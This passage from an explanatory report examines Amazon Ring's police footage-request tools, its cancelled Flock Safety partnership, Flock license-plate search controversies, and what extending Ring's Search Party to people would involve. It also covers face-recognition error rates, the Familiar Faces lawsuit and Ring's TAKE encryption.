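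It is also unclear how often doorbell video solves crimes. The criminologist Ben Stickle told Scientific American that a recording of a package theft is useful only if the camera works and points the right way, the victim calls the police, the police take a report, and somebody works out who the thief is. Akron, Ohio, had handed out nearly all of 460 free Ring doorbells by October 2023, but its detectives said that none had yet directly helped a specific case. NBC News interviewed 40 police agencies working with Ring in eight states and found little concrete evidence for the company's claims about burglary, according to Boing Boing's *Ring does not fight crime, say cops in 8 states* (2020).

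Washington, D.C., which subsidizes private security cameras of various makes, has reported more results. The D.C. Office of Victim Services and Justice Grants' *PSCIP FY24 Annual Report* connects footage from the program with arrests in several serious cases, including four murders. It also says that the crimes the cameras deterred cannot be counted. DCist's *D.C. Pays Residents To Install Home Security Cameras* found that the city had paid for nearly 18,000 cameras by March 2020, but that the areas with the most violent crime were among the least likely to take part.

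## The emails about police requests, and the partnership with Axon

404 Media also obtained two messages about Community Requests that Siminoff sent to staff in September 2025, a few weeks before the October email. Ring had announced the feature that April. It lets police ask residents near an incident for footage, and unlike Search Party, it is meant to help police find people.

Siminoff wrote one of the messages on 4 September, but little of it is public. The Independent's *Leaked email shows Ring CEO using Charlie Kirk’s assassination to justify expansion* reports that he was considering how "public agencies" could use the tool, and quotes only those two words. Ring (2025) announced on its blog the same day that it was starting to roll out Community Requests in the United States, so it is not surprising that he wrote to staff about how agencies would use it.

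He sent the other message after the killing of Charlie Kirk. He wrote that the killing showed "how important the community request tool will be" once Ring had fully rolled it out. He also wanted to create "the conduit for public service agencies to efficiently work with our neighbors" ("neighbors" is Ring's usual word for its customers). He linked to an Instagram video in which an officer reported that investigators had used doorbell footage to track the alleged killer.

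The Kirk message was about Community Requests, not Search Party, but The Independent's headline connects it to Search Party. The article first merges the remark with the October email, then later quotes it from "another leaked email". The Daily Beast wrongly reports that Ring created Community Requests with Flock Safety. Ring's partner at the launch was Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

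Engadget and The Daily Beast report that Siminoff suggested Ring's technology could have helped catch Kirk's killer, but the published quotations are vaguer. The case is also a weak argument for a new tool, because if police had doorbell footage before Ring had fully rolled out Community Requests, they probably got it some other way. A quicker way to request footage could still matter a great deal in a manhunt.

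### How a request works

Only local agencies can file a request. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, these include city and county police and fire departments. An agency needs a verified account on Neighbors and an account with Axon Evidence, Axon's online system for storing evidence. The agency must itself be investigating the incident, so the rules don't allow a local department to file a request on behalf of a federal agency.

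An investigator starts a request in Axon's software by marking the incident's location and drawing a boundary around the area on a map. The investigator then assigns an investigation code and sets the time period the footage should cover (Siminoff, 2025, *Ring announces plans to work with Axon to bring Community Request service*). The request must also describe the incident and give the investigator's contact details. Axon then sends the request to Ring.

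Ring's moderators review the request before publishing it. The rules in Ring's *Community Request*, a page for agencies, require a specific incident, such as a package theft or a missing person, and bar posts about general suspicious activity. A description of a suspect must include at least two distinctive features beyond race, height, age and sex, such as clothing or a means of transport. If moderators enforce this rule, it should prevent the vaguest and most harmful kind of request, in which police ask a whole neighborhood for videos of, say, young Black men.

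Once Ring approves the request, it appears under the agency's name in the Neighbors feed of people in the area. Ring users there also get a phone notification and an email. Camera owners can look through their recordings from the period and choose which to send. They can also type a description, such as "blue sedan" or "person with a package", to find matching videos. People without a Ring camera can comment on the post or contact the investigator.

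Pogue wrote in February 2026 that all of this was manual, with no AI or face recognition. That is no longer quite accurate, because finding a blue sedan from a typed phrase requires software that can recognize what a video shows. But the owner starts this search and it covers only the owner's recordings, whereas in Search Party one neighbor's post starts a scan of other people's recordings.

The chosen clips go directly to Axon Evidence, where the agency controls who can see them. Ring also automatically sends the investigator the owner's home address and email address. Owners can't take a clip back or have it deleted once they've shared it. Owners have 60 days to respond to a request, after which the post stays visible but accepts no more video. The agency can't edit or delete the post, so residents have a lasting record of what police asked for. Axon's system separately records how and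 when the agency collected each video.

Police don't learn who saw or ignored the request, and Ring doesn't tell them how many of its cameras are in the area. Owners can turn off the emails in the Ring app's Control Center, under "Public Safety". They can also hide the posts in the Neighbors feed settings, according to Consumer Reports.

### Ring's earlier tool

Police could ask Ring owners for video long before Axon was involved. EFF said Ring's old police portal emailed every Ring user in the area an officer selected. In 2019, Ring was working with hundreds of police departments and gave them talking points and press release templates, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. Police made more than 20,000 requests in 2020, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025).

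In 2021, during a two-year audit with the Policing Project at New York University's law school, Ring replaced the private emails with public posts. ITPro covered the change in *Amazon’s Ring now requires police to request doorbell videos publicly*. The tool, by then called Request for Assistance, became easier for outsiders to check because they could see what police were asking for.

Ring's *Fact Sheet Neighbors Public Safety Service* (2020) already told police that they could not see who had received or declined a request. Community Requests kept this protection, and Axon took over handling the requests and storing the evidence.

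Ring shut down Request for Assistance in January 2024. EFF (2024) called this a step in the right direction and hoped that Ring would be out of the business of "casual and warrantless police requests". On 22 April 2025, Siminoff, who had returned to run Ring that month, announced the partnership with Axon. The timing suggests he wanted the reversal, although talks with Axon may have begun before he returned. His September emails show he still cared about the reversal.

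Ring may have wanted to go further than Community Requests, which handles recorded clips. In July 2025, *Ring reintroduces video sharing with police* (Roth, 2025) reported that the company was exploring a way to stream live video to police through Axon with the camera owner's permission. Ring states that local police cannot view live feeds or control its cameras.

The number of agencies that use Community Requests is unclear. Pogue gives a figure of 2,000 local police departments. Tom's Guide's *Ring backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell* counted 2,678 police agencies on Ring's map in 2025, up from 2,161 in 2022. But the map shows agencies that have joined Neighbors, and some of them may not have the Axon account they need to file a request. None of these figures is a count of agencies that have filed one.

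### Why Ring uses Axon

Siminoff gave Pogue a practical reason for bringing in Axon. With the earlier tool, Ring had to sign up each police department itself, and "Captain Whatever had to have a login". Axon already works with police and can confirm that a request comes from them. Siminoff said the partnership let Ring "step back", and compared the arrangement to the separation of church and state.

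The comparison is only partly right. Axon verifies the agency and stores the footage, so Ring deals with the police less directly. But Ring still reviews every request, publishes it and alerts its own customers. Police could not reach those customers through the Ring app without Ring's help.

He also told Pogue that "no money trades hands" and called the arrangement "a pro bono commitment". If so, Ring isn't selling access to its customers. Axon can still benefit commercially, because a police department needs an Axon Evidence account to use the feature. Axon's *Quickly collect digital evidence from your community* describes requests to Ring owners as part of a larger product that also lets police contact individual witnesses and find nearby businesses that may have video. Access to Ring's customers makes that product more attractive, even if Axon pays nothing for the access.

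### Cases credited to police requests

Pogue writes that police routinely use Community Requests to catch package and car thieves. He also credits the feature with helping to convict a man who murdered four college students in 2022. Ring did not launch Community Requests until September 2025, so any Ring request that helped at the time of those murders must have come through the earlier tool.

His other prominent example is the gunman in the Brown University and MIT shootings. That case is recent enough for police to have used Community Requests, but Pogue does not explain what footage they got from it or how much it mattered. Police also tried the feature in the search for Nancy Guthrie, with little success. Siminoff explained that the houses in her area were far apart and very few had cameras facing the street.

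The Guthrie search shows that asking for video works only where there are enough cameras and enough owners willing to share footage. A fair measure of the feature would be the share of requests that produced useful evidence. Individual cases can show that a clip sometimes helps, but not how often, or whether police would have found the same clip by knocking on doors.

### When police do not need the owner's permission

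If an owner ignores a Community Request, police may still get the video from Ring with a search warrant, which a court issues only if there is probable cause. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* distinguish between "content", which includes video, and "non-content" information such as a customer's name, address and billing details. A subpoena, which police can usually get without substantive review by a judge, may be enough for non-content information but not for video.

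Ring tells the account owner before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or there are clear signs that the owner has used Ring's products illegally. It also objects to demands that it considers too broad, and gives the example of a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city. Police can ask Ring to preserve information for 90 days, and then for another 90, which gives them time to get a warrant.

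The table combines the numbers of search warrants from Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* (2020), which covers 2019, and *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021).

| Ring's response to search warrants | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Provided everything requested | 287 | 830 |
| Provided part of it | 136 | 146 |
| Provided nothing | 113 | 634 |
| Total | 536 | 1,610 |

The number of warrants tripled in a year, while the share that produced at least some information fell from 79 percent to 61 percent. Ring may have resisted more, or it may have had no saved video to give. Legal demands rose another 65 percent in 2021, and more than 85 percent of them came through search warrants, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Some of the growth probably came from Ring selling more cameras. These totals are small next to the more than 20,000 voluntary requests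 that police made in 2020, each of which could reach many owners.

Federal law allows Ring to hand over video without a warrant or the owner's consent in an emergency, which Ring's guidelines limit to imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. Ring normally tells the owner afterwards, but it can choose not to if it believes that doing so could be dangerous or counterproductive.

Amazon disclosed in a letter dated 1 July 2022 that Ring had shared 11 videos under this exception so far that year (Fortune, 2022). Brian Huseman, an Amazon vice president, wrote that Ring had made "a good-faith determination" of imminent danger each time. Siminoff described the standard to Pogue as "literally like a murderer in the house kind of thing". He said such cases were very rare but would not say how rare.

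Eleven videos in half a year is very few for a company with millions of customers, but the figure is more than four years old, and Siminoff did not give a current one when Pogue asked. No judge has to approve Ring's decision to share a video in advance, and in 2024 EFF was still "deeply skeptical" that police and Ring could properly judge what counts as an emergency.

### What the new encryption changes

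Ring has since made it harder for itself to hand over video. In August 2026 it announced Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which will become the default for all customers. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) explains that each camera encrypts its video with keys that change often, and that Ring deletes its copy of the keys after 24 hours. Until then, Ring can use them only inside a protected part of its cloud, to run features the owner has turned on. The owner's phone and other devices keep their own keys.

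Ring now states in its guidelines that it has no access to video protected by TAKE. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Ring would respond to a valid legal demand by providing encrypted video files and non-video information. Police who served Ring with a warrant would therefore receive files they could not watch without getting a key elsewhere.

The gradual rollout began in September 2026, and older recordings keep their original protection. In *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) wrote for EFF that the system might add a "speed bump" for anyone trying to get full video but falls well short of the privacy people should demand. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE* called the system "a big security improvement", even though the campaign group was urging people to turn off their Ring cameras for Halloween.

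TAKE does not protect a clip after its owner has sent it to police. If the encryption works as Ring describes, it could make Community Requests more important, because police will more often need the owner's help to see a video.

### Whether voluntary requests build a police network

EFF opposed the Axon partnership from early on. In *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* (2025), it accused Ring of "pivoting back to being a tool of mass surveillance" after years of reforms forced by public pressure. Siminoff, however, argued to Pogue that when something bad happens nearby, people should be able to share their video "as long as it's their choice".

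His reply is a good answer to the fear that police can search Ring cameras whenever they like. Through Community Requests, police can only ask for footage, and an owner who ignores the request shares nothing. Police don't find out about the refusal, so owners have little reason to feel pressured. The feature therefore differs from a network that police can search themselves, and "mass surveillance" is too strong a term for it as Ring describes it.

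But the owner's choice does not protect the other people in the video. If ten households on one route each sent police a clip of the same man, investigators could follow him from house to house without his consent. People would match the clips more slowly than software, but the result would be much like a person search. Most residents would welcome this if the man were a burglar, but they might not if he had been walking home from a protest.

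Ring's own argument for Community Requests adds to the worry. The company calls going door to door for video "analog and inefficient" and promises police a faster way to ask, but the inefficiency also limited how often they asked. Officers may knock on 200 doors after a shooting, but they are unlikely to do so for a stolen package. With Community Requests, asking those 200 households takes a few minutes, and Ring lists package theft among the incidents that qualify. Because the requests are posted publicly, residents can at least notice if their police department starts asking too often.

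Ring also has little control over a clip after police receive it. Its rules limit who can file a request, but the police agency controls access to the footage. Siminoff told Pogue that Ring had no relationship with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and had never given it data. That doesn't rule out a local department later sharing footage with ICE. Fight for the Future objects to Axon in particular because of Axon's ties to Customs and Border Protection, but those ties are not evidence that the border agency has received video from Ring owners.

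Ring could in principle combine Community Requests with Search Party, so that a police request would start an automatic scan of every camera in the area. Owners would then get an alert with the suspect's picture beside their own clip, and could still choose whether to share it. This would remove the main practical limit on Community Requests, which is that owners have to look for the footage themselves. Siminoff does not propose this combination in the published lines of any of the three emails.

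## The cancelled partnership with Flock Safety

Axon was the first company through which police could send Community Requests, and Flock Safety was supposed to be the second. Ring and Flock announced the partnership in October 2025 and cancelled it the following February, before it launched. By then some Ring customers wrongly believed that their video was already reaching immigration authorities through Flock. They still had good reason to be wary of Flock, because of what police had done with its license plate cameras.

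### One search, 83,345 cameras

Flock sells cameras that photograph every passing vehicle. Its software records the plate, time and place, and alerts police when a car on a "hot list" drives by (Gioino, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, 2026). Thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search the data (ABC7 New York, *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network*, 2026), and they don't need a warrant to do so (Engadget, *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*).

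A Flock spokesperson told Gioino that the technology just shows a plate in one place at one time. That is true of a single photograph, but police can search many cameras at once, including other departments' cameras. Each customer owns its data and can share it with one other department, or with all departments within a set distance, in the state or in the country. If a town shares its data nationally, an officer a thousand miles away can search it for a car without asking anyone there about that search.

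On 9 May 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's license plate cameras twice for a woman's car. Both times he gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", according to logs obtained by EFF. The first search covered a week of data from 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a month of data from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* revealed the larger search later that month and reported that it included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

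The sheriff told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death. Flock called her a missing person and insisted she had never been under criminal investigation. But EFF later obtained records in which deputies described the case as a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The deputies had also asked prosecutors whether they could charge her for taking abortion pills, and learned they could not.

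A month later, the sergeant wrote that he had worried her partner had hurt her. The partner had reported the abortion to the sheriff's office, and he later faced charges for assaulting her. Concern for her safety may therefore have been part of the motive, but the records contradict the sheriff's claim that she was never under investigation.

Flock has since stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. In some states it also blocks searches whose stated reason concerns immigration or reproductive care, although EFF objects that an officer can get around this by entering a vaguer reason.

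In August 2026 Flock announced broader changes, which police customers must adopt by 1 January 2027. They will have to link each search to a case, and Flock will normally keep data for seven days instead of 30. Customers will also be able to limit outside agencies' searches of their data to certain types of offense, so a city could block immigration searches.

In the Texas case, the shorter retention period would have cut the second search from a month of data to about a week. The case number requirement would have made no difference, because the sergeant entered the number of a real investigation both times. A city that allowed outside searches for death investigations might also have allowed his.

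### Flock and immigration enforcement

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local police were running Flock searches on behalf of ICE, which had no direct access. That August it reported that Customs and Border Protection had been able to search more than 80,000 Flock cameras directly. One police department told 404 Media that it had not known it was sharing data with the agency.

Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, its chief executive, Langley (2025), then acknowledged "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE. He conceded that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and said Flock had paused all its federal pilots.

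Flock says it does not work with ICE or share customers' data on its own initiative. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) states that sharing with federal agencies is off by default and that the company removed those agencies from its statewide and national searches in August 2025. A police department can still choose to give a federal agency access, and Flock says it cannot change that decision.

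This answers the charge that Flock hands data to ICE, but ICE can still get the data indirectly. A lawyer at the Institute for Justice (2025), a public interest law firm, pointed out that federal agents "can just ask other Flock customers to run searches". The ACLU also found that Flock's default contract lets the company share data for "investigative purposes", even if a police department has restricted the data to its own officers. Cities have good reason to check their contracts for this clause, but it isn't evidence that Flock has used the clause to help ICE.

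### What the link would have carried

Ring and Flock announced the deal on 16 October 2025, Ring (2025) in a blog post and Flock Safety (2025) in a press release. Some later dates given for the announcement come from follow-up pieces. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) appeared on 28 October, and a second post by Flock Safety (2025) carries two dates, 31 October and 3 November. Siminoff wrote his email about Search Party in early October, shortly before the announcement.

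The link would have let police file Community Requests from FlockOS or Flock Nova, the software Flock's police customers use to run investigations. These requests would have followed the same rules as requests from Axon. If a camera owner chose to send a clip, Flock would have packaged it and delivered it to the agency that asked.

So requests would have gone from Flock's software to Ring, and camera owners would have chosen which clips to send back. Neither company described live video, a way for police to search Ring's recordings themselves, or a transfer of license plate data to Ring. Nor did they suggest that other departments could search the clips, as they can search plate data.

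A clip could still have reached ICE if the local department had passed it on, which Pogue accurately described as possible "in theory, indirectly". Axon's customers can pass on clips too, so this was not unique to Flock. But Ring customers could dislike the Flock deal without believing in a secret data feed, because it would have opened Community Requests to more departments through a company that had recently had to correct its own account of its federal work.

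### The reasons for the cancellation

On 12 February 2026, Ring (2026) announced that it and Flock Safety had jointly decided to cancel their planned integration. Ring said it had found after a "comprehensive review" that the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". The integration had never launched, so no Ring customer's video had gone to Flock. Flock Safety confirmed this in *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026).

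Flock gave a different reason from Ring's that day, though news reports often attribute Ring's explanation to both companies. According to Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026), the companies cancelled because of what Flock had heard from customers, public officials and communities about "accountability, transparency, and lawful use". Flock gave a reason similar to Ring's only in March, when a spokesperson told Gioino that the link would have been difficult to build with current resources.

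Ring's and Flock's reasons could both be true. Ring's is hard to check from outside, and the timing is inconclusive. Ring took about five months to go from announcing the Axon partnership to rolling out Community Requests, and the Flock partnership was only four months old when the companies cancelled it, so the work was not obviously late. But Ring had just built a similar link with Axon and should have had a fair idea of how much work another would take. Flock's explanation comes closer to conceding that public opinion mattered.

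Neither company mentioned the Super Bowl advertisement, which had aired four days earlier, but many others did. Janjevic (2026), in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*, called the commercial the trigger, and Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) gave the same explanation in its headline. The timing makes it likely that the outcry played a part, but it probably wasn't the whole cause. Android Authority's *Ring cancels controversial integration after major user backlash and privacy concerns* (2026) reported the day after the cancellation that there had been "weeks of public backlash", so people had been complaining about the Flock deal before they saw the advertisement. The advertisement may have sped up a decision that Ring was already considering.

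404 Media published the leaked email six days after the cancellation, so the cancellation could not have been Ring's response to its publication.

### Why the stories ran together

The advertisement was for Search Party, and the Flock deal concerned Community Requests. But the two features look similar to a camera owner, because both put posts on Neighbors and leave the owner to decide whether to share a clip. Someone alarmed to see a neighborhood's cameras looking for a dog could easily assume that police were involved.

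Worry about ICE then connected the Flock partnership to Search Party. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* reports that some of the people on Reddit who urged others to return their Ring cameras after the advertisement claimed that footage might reach ICE through Flock. When Ring cancelled the deal that same week, it appeared to be giving in to the complaint about Search Party, although it had not changed that feature.

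Some of the coverage made the confusion worse. A photo caption in Gioino's article reported that cities had dropped Flock "after Ring removed the software from its cameras". Ring's cameras had no Flock software on them, and the article quotes Ring as saying that the link was "never live". The headline describes cities as joining Amazon in cutting ties with Flock, but the article also reports that at least 30 cities had cancelled their contracts since the start of 2025, so Amazon was also joining cities that had already cut ties.

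A Flock spokesperson complained that the company had not known the advertisement was coming and "didn't have anything to do with it". The complaint was fair, but cities had their own reasons for leaving Flock. The company had told Santa Cruz, for instance, that agencies outside California had been able to search the city's cameras in violation of state law.

### What the cancellation left in place

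The cancellation closed a route that no police department had used. Departments that work with Axon can still file Community Requests, and Ring promised to "continue with our current partners" in a version of its statement quoted by Police1. Ring used much of its own notice to defend the feature, citing the shooting near Brown University in December 2025, after which seven neighbors shared 168 videos within hours of a police request. According to Ring, one video revealed a new witness, who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle. This is the company's own account, but it explains what the footage contributed, unlike most success stories about Community Requests.

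The concern about immigration enforcement also remains after the cancellation, since police can still pass on clips they receive through Axon. They can also still combine Ring video with Flock data, though less conveniently without a connection between the products. If a license plate is readable in a clip, an officer whose department uses Flock can search for the number there.

Ring avoided a closer association with Flock, whose reputation got much worse during 2026. By August, more than 50 agencies or local governments had cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off their cameras that year, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock, cited by ABC7 New York. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) recounts that The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching license plate databases for unauthorized purposes. Many of the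 officers were men spying on wives, girlfriends or exes.

Neither company had announced a revival of the plan by early December 2026. When Flock cancelled the deal in February, its press release left some room for a revival by describing the company as "pausing further exploration" of a partnership. But Flock now has other priorities. On 2 December it announced it was cutting nearly 400 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) describes plans for a separate drone business and new protections against misuse of Flock's plate readers, but does not mention Ring.

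Ring has not ruled out a similar deal. When it announced the Flock partnership, it planned to connect Community Requests to other "established providers," and in its cancellation notice it promised only to evaluate future partnerships carefully.

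## What it would take for Search Party to look for people

Police who ask Ring owners for footage still depend on those owners to look through it. If Search Party were extended to people, software would search footage from many owners' cameras, as it already does for lost dogs. This kind of search has five parts, and Ring already has some of them.

| Part | Search Party for dogs | A person search |
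|---|---|---|
| Description of the target | A photo in a post on Neighbors | A photo of a face, or a clip of a stranger |
| Matching software | Compares dogs by breed, size and markings | Would compare faces, or clothing, build and gait |
| Footage | Saved video from many owners' outdoor cameras | Could use the same video |
| Who may start a search | The public, but only around the pet owner's home | Ring would have to choose: relatives, any neighbor, police |
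| Who sees a match first | The camera's owner | Ring would have to choose |

Ring has the footage, which is probably the hardest part for a competitor to copy. Search Party now works in the United Kingdom as well as the United States, according to Ring's help page.

The last two parts are rules, which Ring can rewrite, as it did in February 2026 when it let people without Ring cameras start a search. Neither that change nor Amazon's goal of helping more than 4,000 American animal shelters use Search Party depends on better dog recognition.

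Some targets are easier to describe than others. A family looking for a missing grandfather has plenty of photos and may know what he was wearing. Police looking for a burglar may have only a few seconds of footage of a man in a mask. Search Party clearly lacks the matching software, and there are two ways to build it.

### Recognizing a face

Face recognition software finds a face in a video frame and turns it into a list of numbers. The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over Ring's face recognition, calls this list a "face print". Two face prints of the same person should be similar, and the developer decides how similar two prints must be to count as a match. Requiring more similarity reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

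Face recognition works extremely well with good photos. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in an evaluation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the best software missed the right person less than 0.2 percent of the time when searching a collection of 12 million people. But those photos were good-quality portraits, while a doorbell camera may catch somebody from above, at night, in a hood, or as a small figure across the street.

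A face search might find people who come to the door but miss many who only walk past, because they are too far from the camera. EFF asked Ring whether its face recognition would stop working beyond 30 feet. Ring gave no figure, but said it had focused on people close enough to the door for the owner to see and greet them.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. In a second NIST evaluation, published in 2019, the same three researchers found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. EFF raises the same concern about Ring, particularly for dark-skinned women. Amazon (2025) told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that Ring tests its software across gender, ethnicity and age but does not publish detailed results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Ring's software makes errors or how much the error rate differs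 between groups.

### Matching clothing, build and gait

The other method, which researchers call person re-identification, compares whole bodies instead of faces. The software tries to tell whether a man in a green coat on one camera is the same man seen on the next. It can work when the person is far away or facing away from the camera, and it needs only a clip from one of the cameras, not an earlier photo of the person.

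The great weakness of person re-identification is that it often fails when people change their clothes. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu et al., 2022) presents software and tests it on a standard set of images from three cameras. The software's first choice was right every time when people wore the same clothes, but only 55 percent of the time after they had changed.

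A person's walk is harder to change than their coat, but it is difficult to measure outside a laboratory. *OpenGait* (Fan and colleagues, 2023) reported that its software identified 97.6 percent of people walking normally in a laboratory and 64.6 percent of shoppers in a supermarket. Newer software probably does better on both tests, but a doorbell camera would still often record only a few steps, partly hidden by a hedge or a parked car.

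Uniforms would be another common source of error, since two delivery drivers from the same company can look almost identical from across the road. Matching people by clothing suits a search over a few hours better than one over several weeks. Clothing might be the most useful clue for finding a child who went missing at lunchtime.

A search by clothing alone would also arguably not use biometrics, the body measurements that face recognition relies on. Ring says the dog search "does not process human biometrics," but that would not rule out adding a clothing search later, even if Ring made the same promise about it.

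### One man and 10,000 passers-by

Suppose Ring searched a day of footage from 200 cameras for one man, and each camera recorded 50 people besides him. The software would have to compare him with 10,000 sightings of other people. Suppose he passed five of the cameras and the software recognized him on four.

If the software wrongly matches one sighting in 1,000, it will produce 10 false alerts along with the four correct ones. Only 29 percent of the alerts would show the right man, even though the software correctly rejects 99.9 percent of sightings of other people. In general, with T correct matches, N sightings of other people and a false match rate of f, the share of correct alerts is T / (T + fN).

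| False match rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 29 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 80 percent |

These rates are illustrations, not measurements of Ring's software. The table is also generous, because a stricter threshold would cut the false alerts but probably miss the man more often. If the search ran for a week and he appeared on only one day, the middle row would have 70 false alerts and the share of correct alerts would drop to 5 percent. If he had left town before the search began, every alert would be false.

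NIST found that wrong matches are more common for some groups than for others. For a group that the software wrongly matches ten times as often, a rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in 1,000, which is the next row up in the table.

False alerts would probably also fall mostly on residents who resemble the wanted man. One such resident would set off camera after camera on his way to the bus, and the alerts would look like the suspect's trail. Camera owners could check each clip against the photo, but many would make the same mistake as the software, because it would have picked out people who look like the suspect. A wrong match would also matter more than in a search for a dog, since it could bring the police to somebody's door.

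### The tools Ring already has for people

Ring already sells face recognition through a feature called Familiar Faces, which began reaching customers in the United States and Canada in December 2025 and is off by default. Its alerts identify people by name, as in "Emma at Front Door", instead of reporting only that a person is there. TechRadar reported a limit of 50 faces when the feature reached the United Kingdom in April 2026.

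The software has to examine other people's faces to pick out Emma's. Ring and Amazon gave different answers about how long they keep data on unnamed people. Ring told EFF that it removes an unnamed face if the person doesn't reappear within the customer's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. Under that rule, it might never remove the face of a mail carrier who comes every day. Amazon told Markey that same month that the limit was 30 days.

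Familiar Faces works within one customer's account, so when a customer labels a face "Emma", the label doesn't appear on a neighbor's cameras. Ring processes the faces in its cloud and lists "database isolation" among its protections. If that term means Ring stores each customer's faces separately, it would explain why Ring told EFF that it could not trace a face across its cameras. But Ring designed that separation and could build a system without it.

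Ring's other tool, Video Search, finds people without identifying them. Owners can use this typed search when police ask for footage, and it covers only their own recordings. TechRepublic's *Ring’s New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* (2026) lists it with Familiar Faces among the AI features that depend on a customer's subscription, device and location.

Video Search may be closer to a person search than it looks. If Ring searched for "person with a package" across 200 households, it would return many people at noon but might return only one at three in the morning. That would be a crude way to find a particular person, but it wouldn't require face recognition, and it could start from the written suspect description that police already put in a Community Request.

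### The lawsuit over Familiar Faces

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sued Over Ring Security Camera Facial Recognition Feature* (2 June 2026) reports that Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon over Familiar Faces. He alleges that the feature collected his facial data without his consent while he was visiting friends and family, and that it stores such data for up to six months. Six months is also the longest storage period Ring gave EFF.

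He wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose facial data the feature had collected, with a separate group for Virginians. The complaint makes claims under Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime laws, as well as broader claims such as negligence and intrusion, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. It also accuses Ring of having no adequate policy for children who walk past a camera.

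The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*. Hagens Berman, the law firm bringing it, has filed an amended complaint and lists the case as active before Judge Kymberly Evanson in the federal court for western Washington.

Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. They mainly argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their faces, and that the plaintiffs cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized (Kimery, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, 22 September 2026).

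The first argument may be legally sound, but it also illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint. A visitor usually has no way to know whether a doorbell has Familiar Faces turned on. Amazon leaves it to the camera's owner to notify visitors and get their consent, and the app reminds the owner to follow the law.

The motion to dismiss is the latest step in the case that the press has covered. In mid-October CNET still described the suit as a proposed class action, alongside two against Google over its Nest cameras, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). "Proposed" means the court had not yet agreed to let the plaintiffs represent the rest of the proposed class.

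The suit is about face recognition on individual owners' cameras, so it is not evidence that Ring has built a person search, but it does bear on whether Ring could build one that uses face recognition. Ring already leaves Familiar Faces off in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, because of their privacy laws. A search of many owners' cameras would raise the same question about consent for far more people, and a ruling for the plaintiffs could make consent a problem in other places too.

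### What Ring can still analyze under TAKE

Ring's new default encryption, TAKE, doesn't rule out searching for people, because Ring can analyze video during the 24 hours before it deletes its keys to it.

In its white paper, Ring describes an encryption group for each camera. The group includes the camera, the owner's phones and a "cloud member" that represents Ring's services. The video gets a new key every five minutes. Newer cameras encrypt the video themselves, while Ring encrypts video from older ones as soon as it arrives in the cloud.

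Ring manages its copy of the keys inside an enclave, an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that Ring's staff cannot log into. When a feature such as Video Search needs a recording, the enclave releases that recording's key to the service that runs the feature. The service then decrypts and analyzes the video.

The enclave protects the keys, but the analysis happens outside it. Ring says the service keeps each key only in memory and wipes it afterwards. The company also says it is exploring whether to run these services in enclaves.

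Once a key is 24 hours old, Ring overwrites the secret behind it with the output of a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and it keeps no backup of the secret. Ring can then process the video only if the owner's app sends a key. The app does this when the owner does something that requires it, such as playing an old clip, and Ring cannot make the app send one.

The white paper never mentions Search Party, but the feature almost certainly works under TAKE, because its analysis runs in Ring's cloud and Ring states that TAKE preserves "the full set of Ring features". TAKE would limit how far back a search could go. If a dog escaped on Monday and its owner began a search on Wednesday evening, Ring would no longer have its own keys to Monday's video. Ring could get around this by having software note every dog's appearance at the time of recording, but it has not said whether Search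 Party does so.

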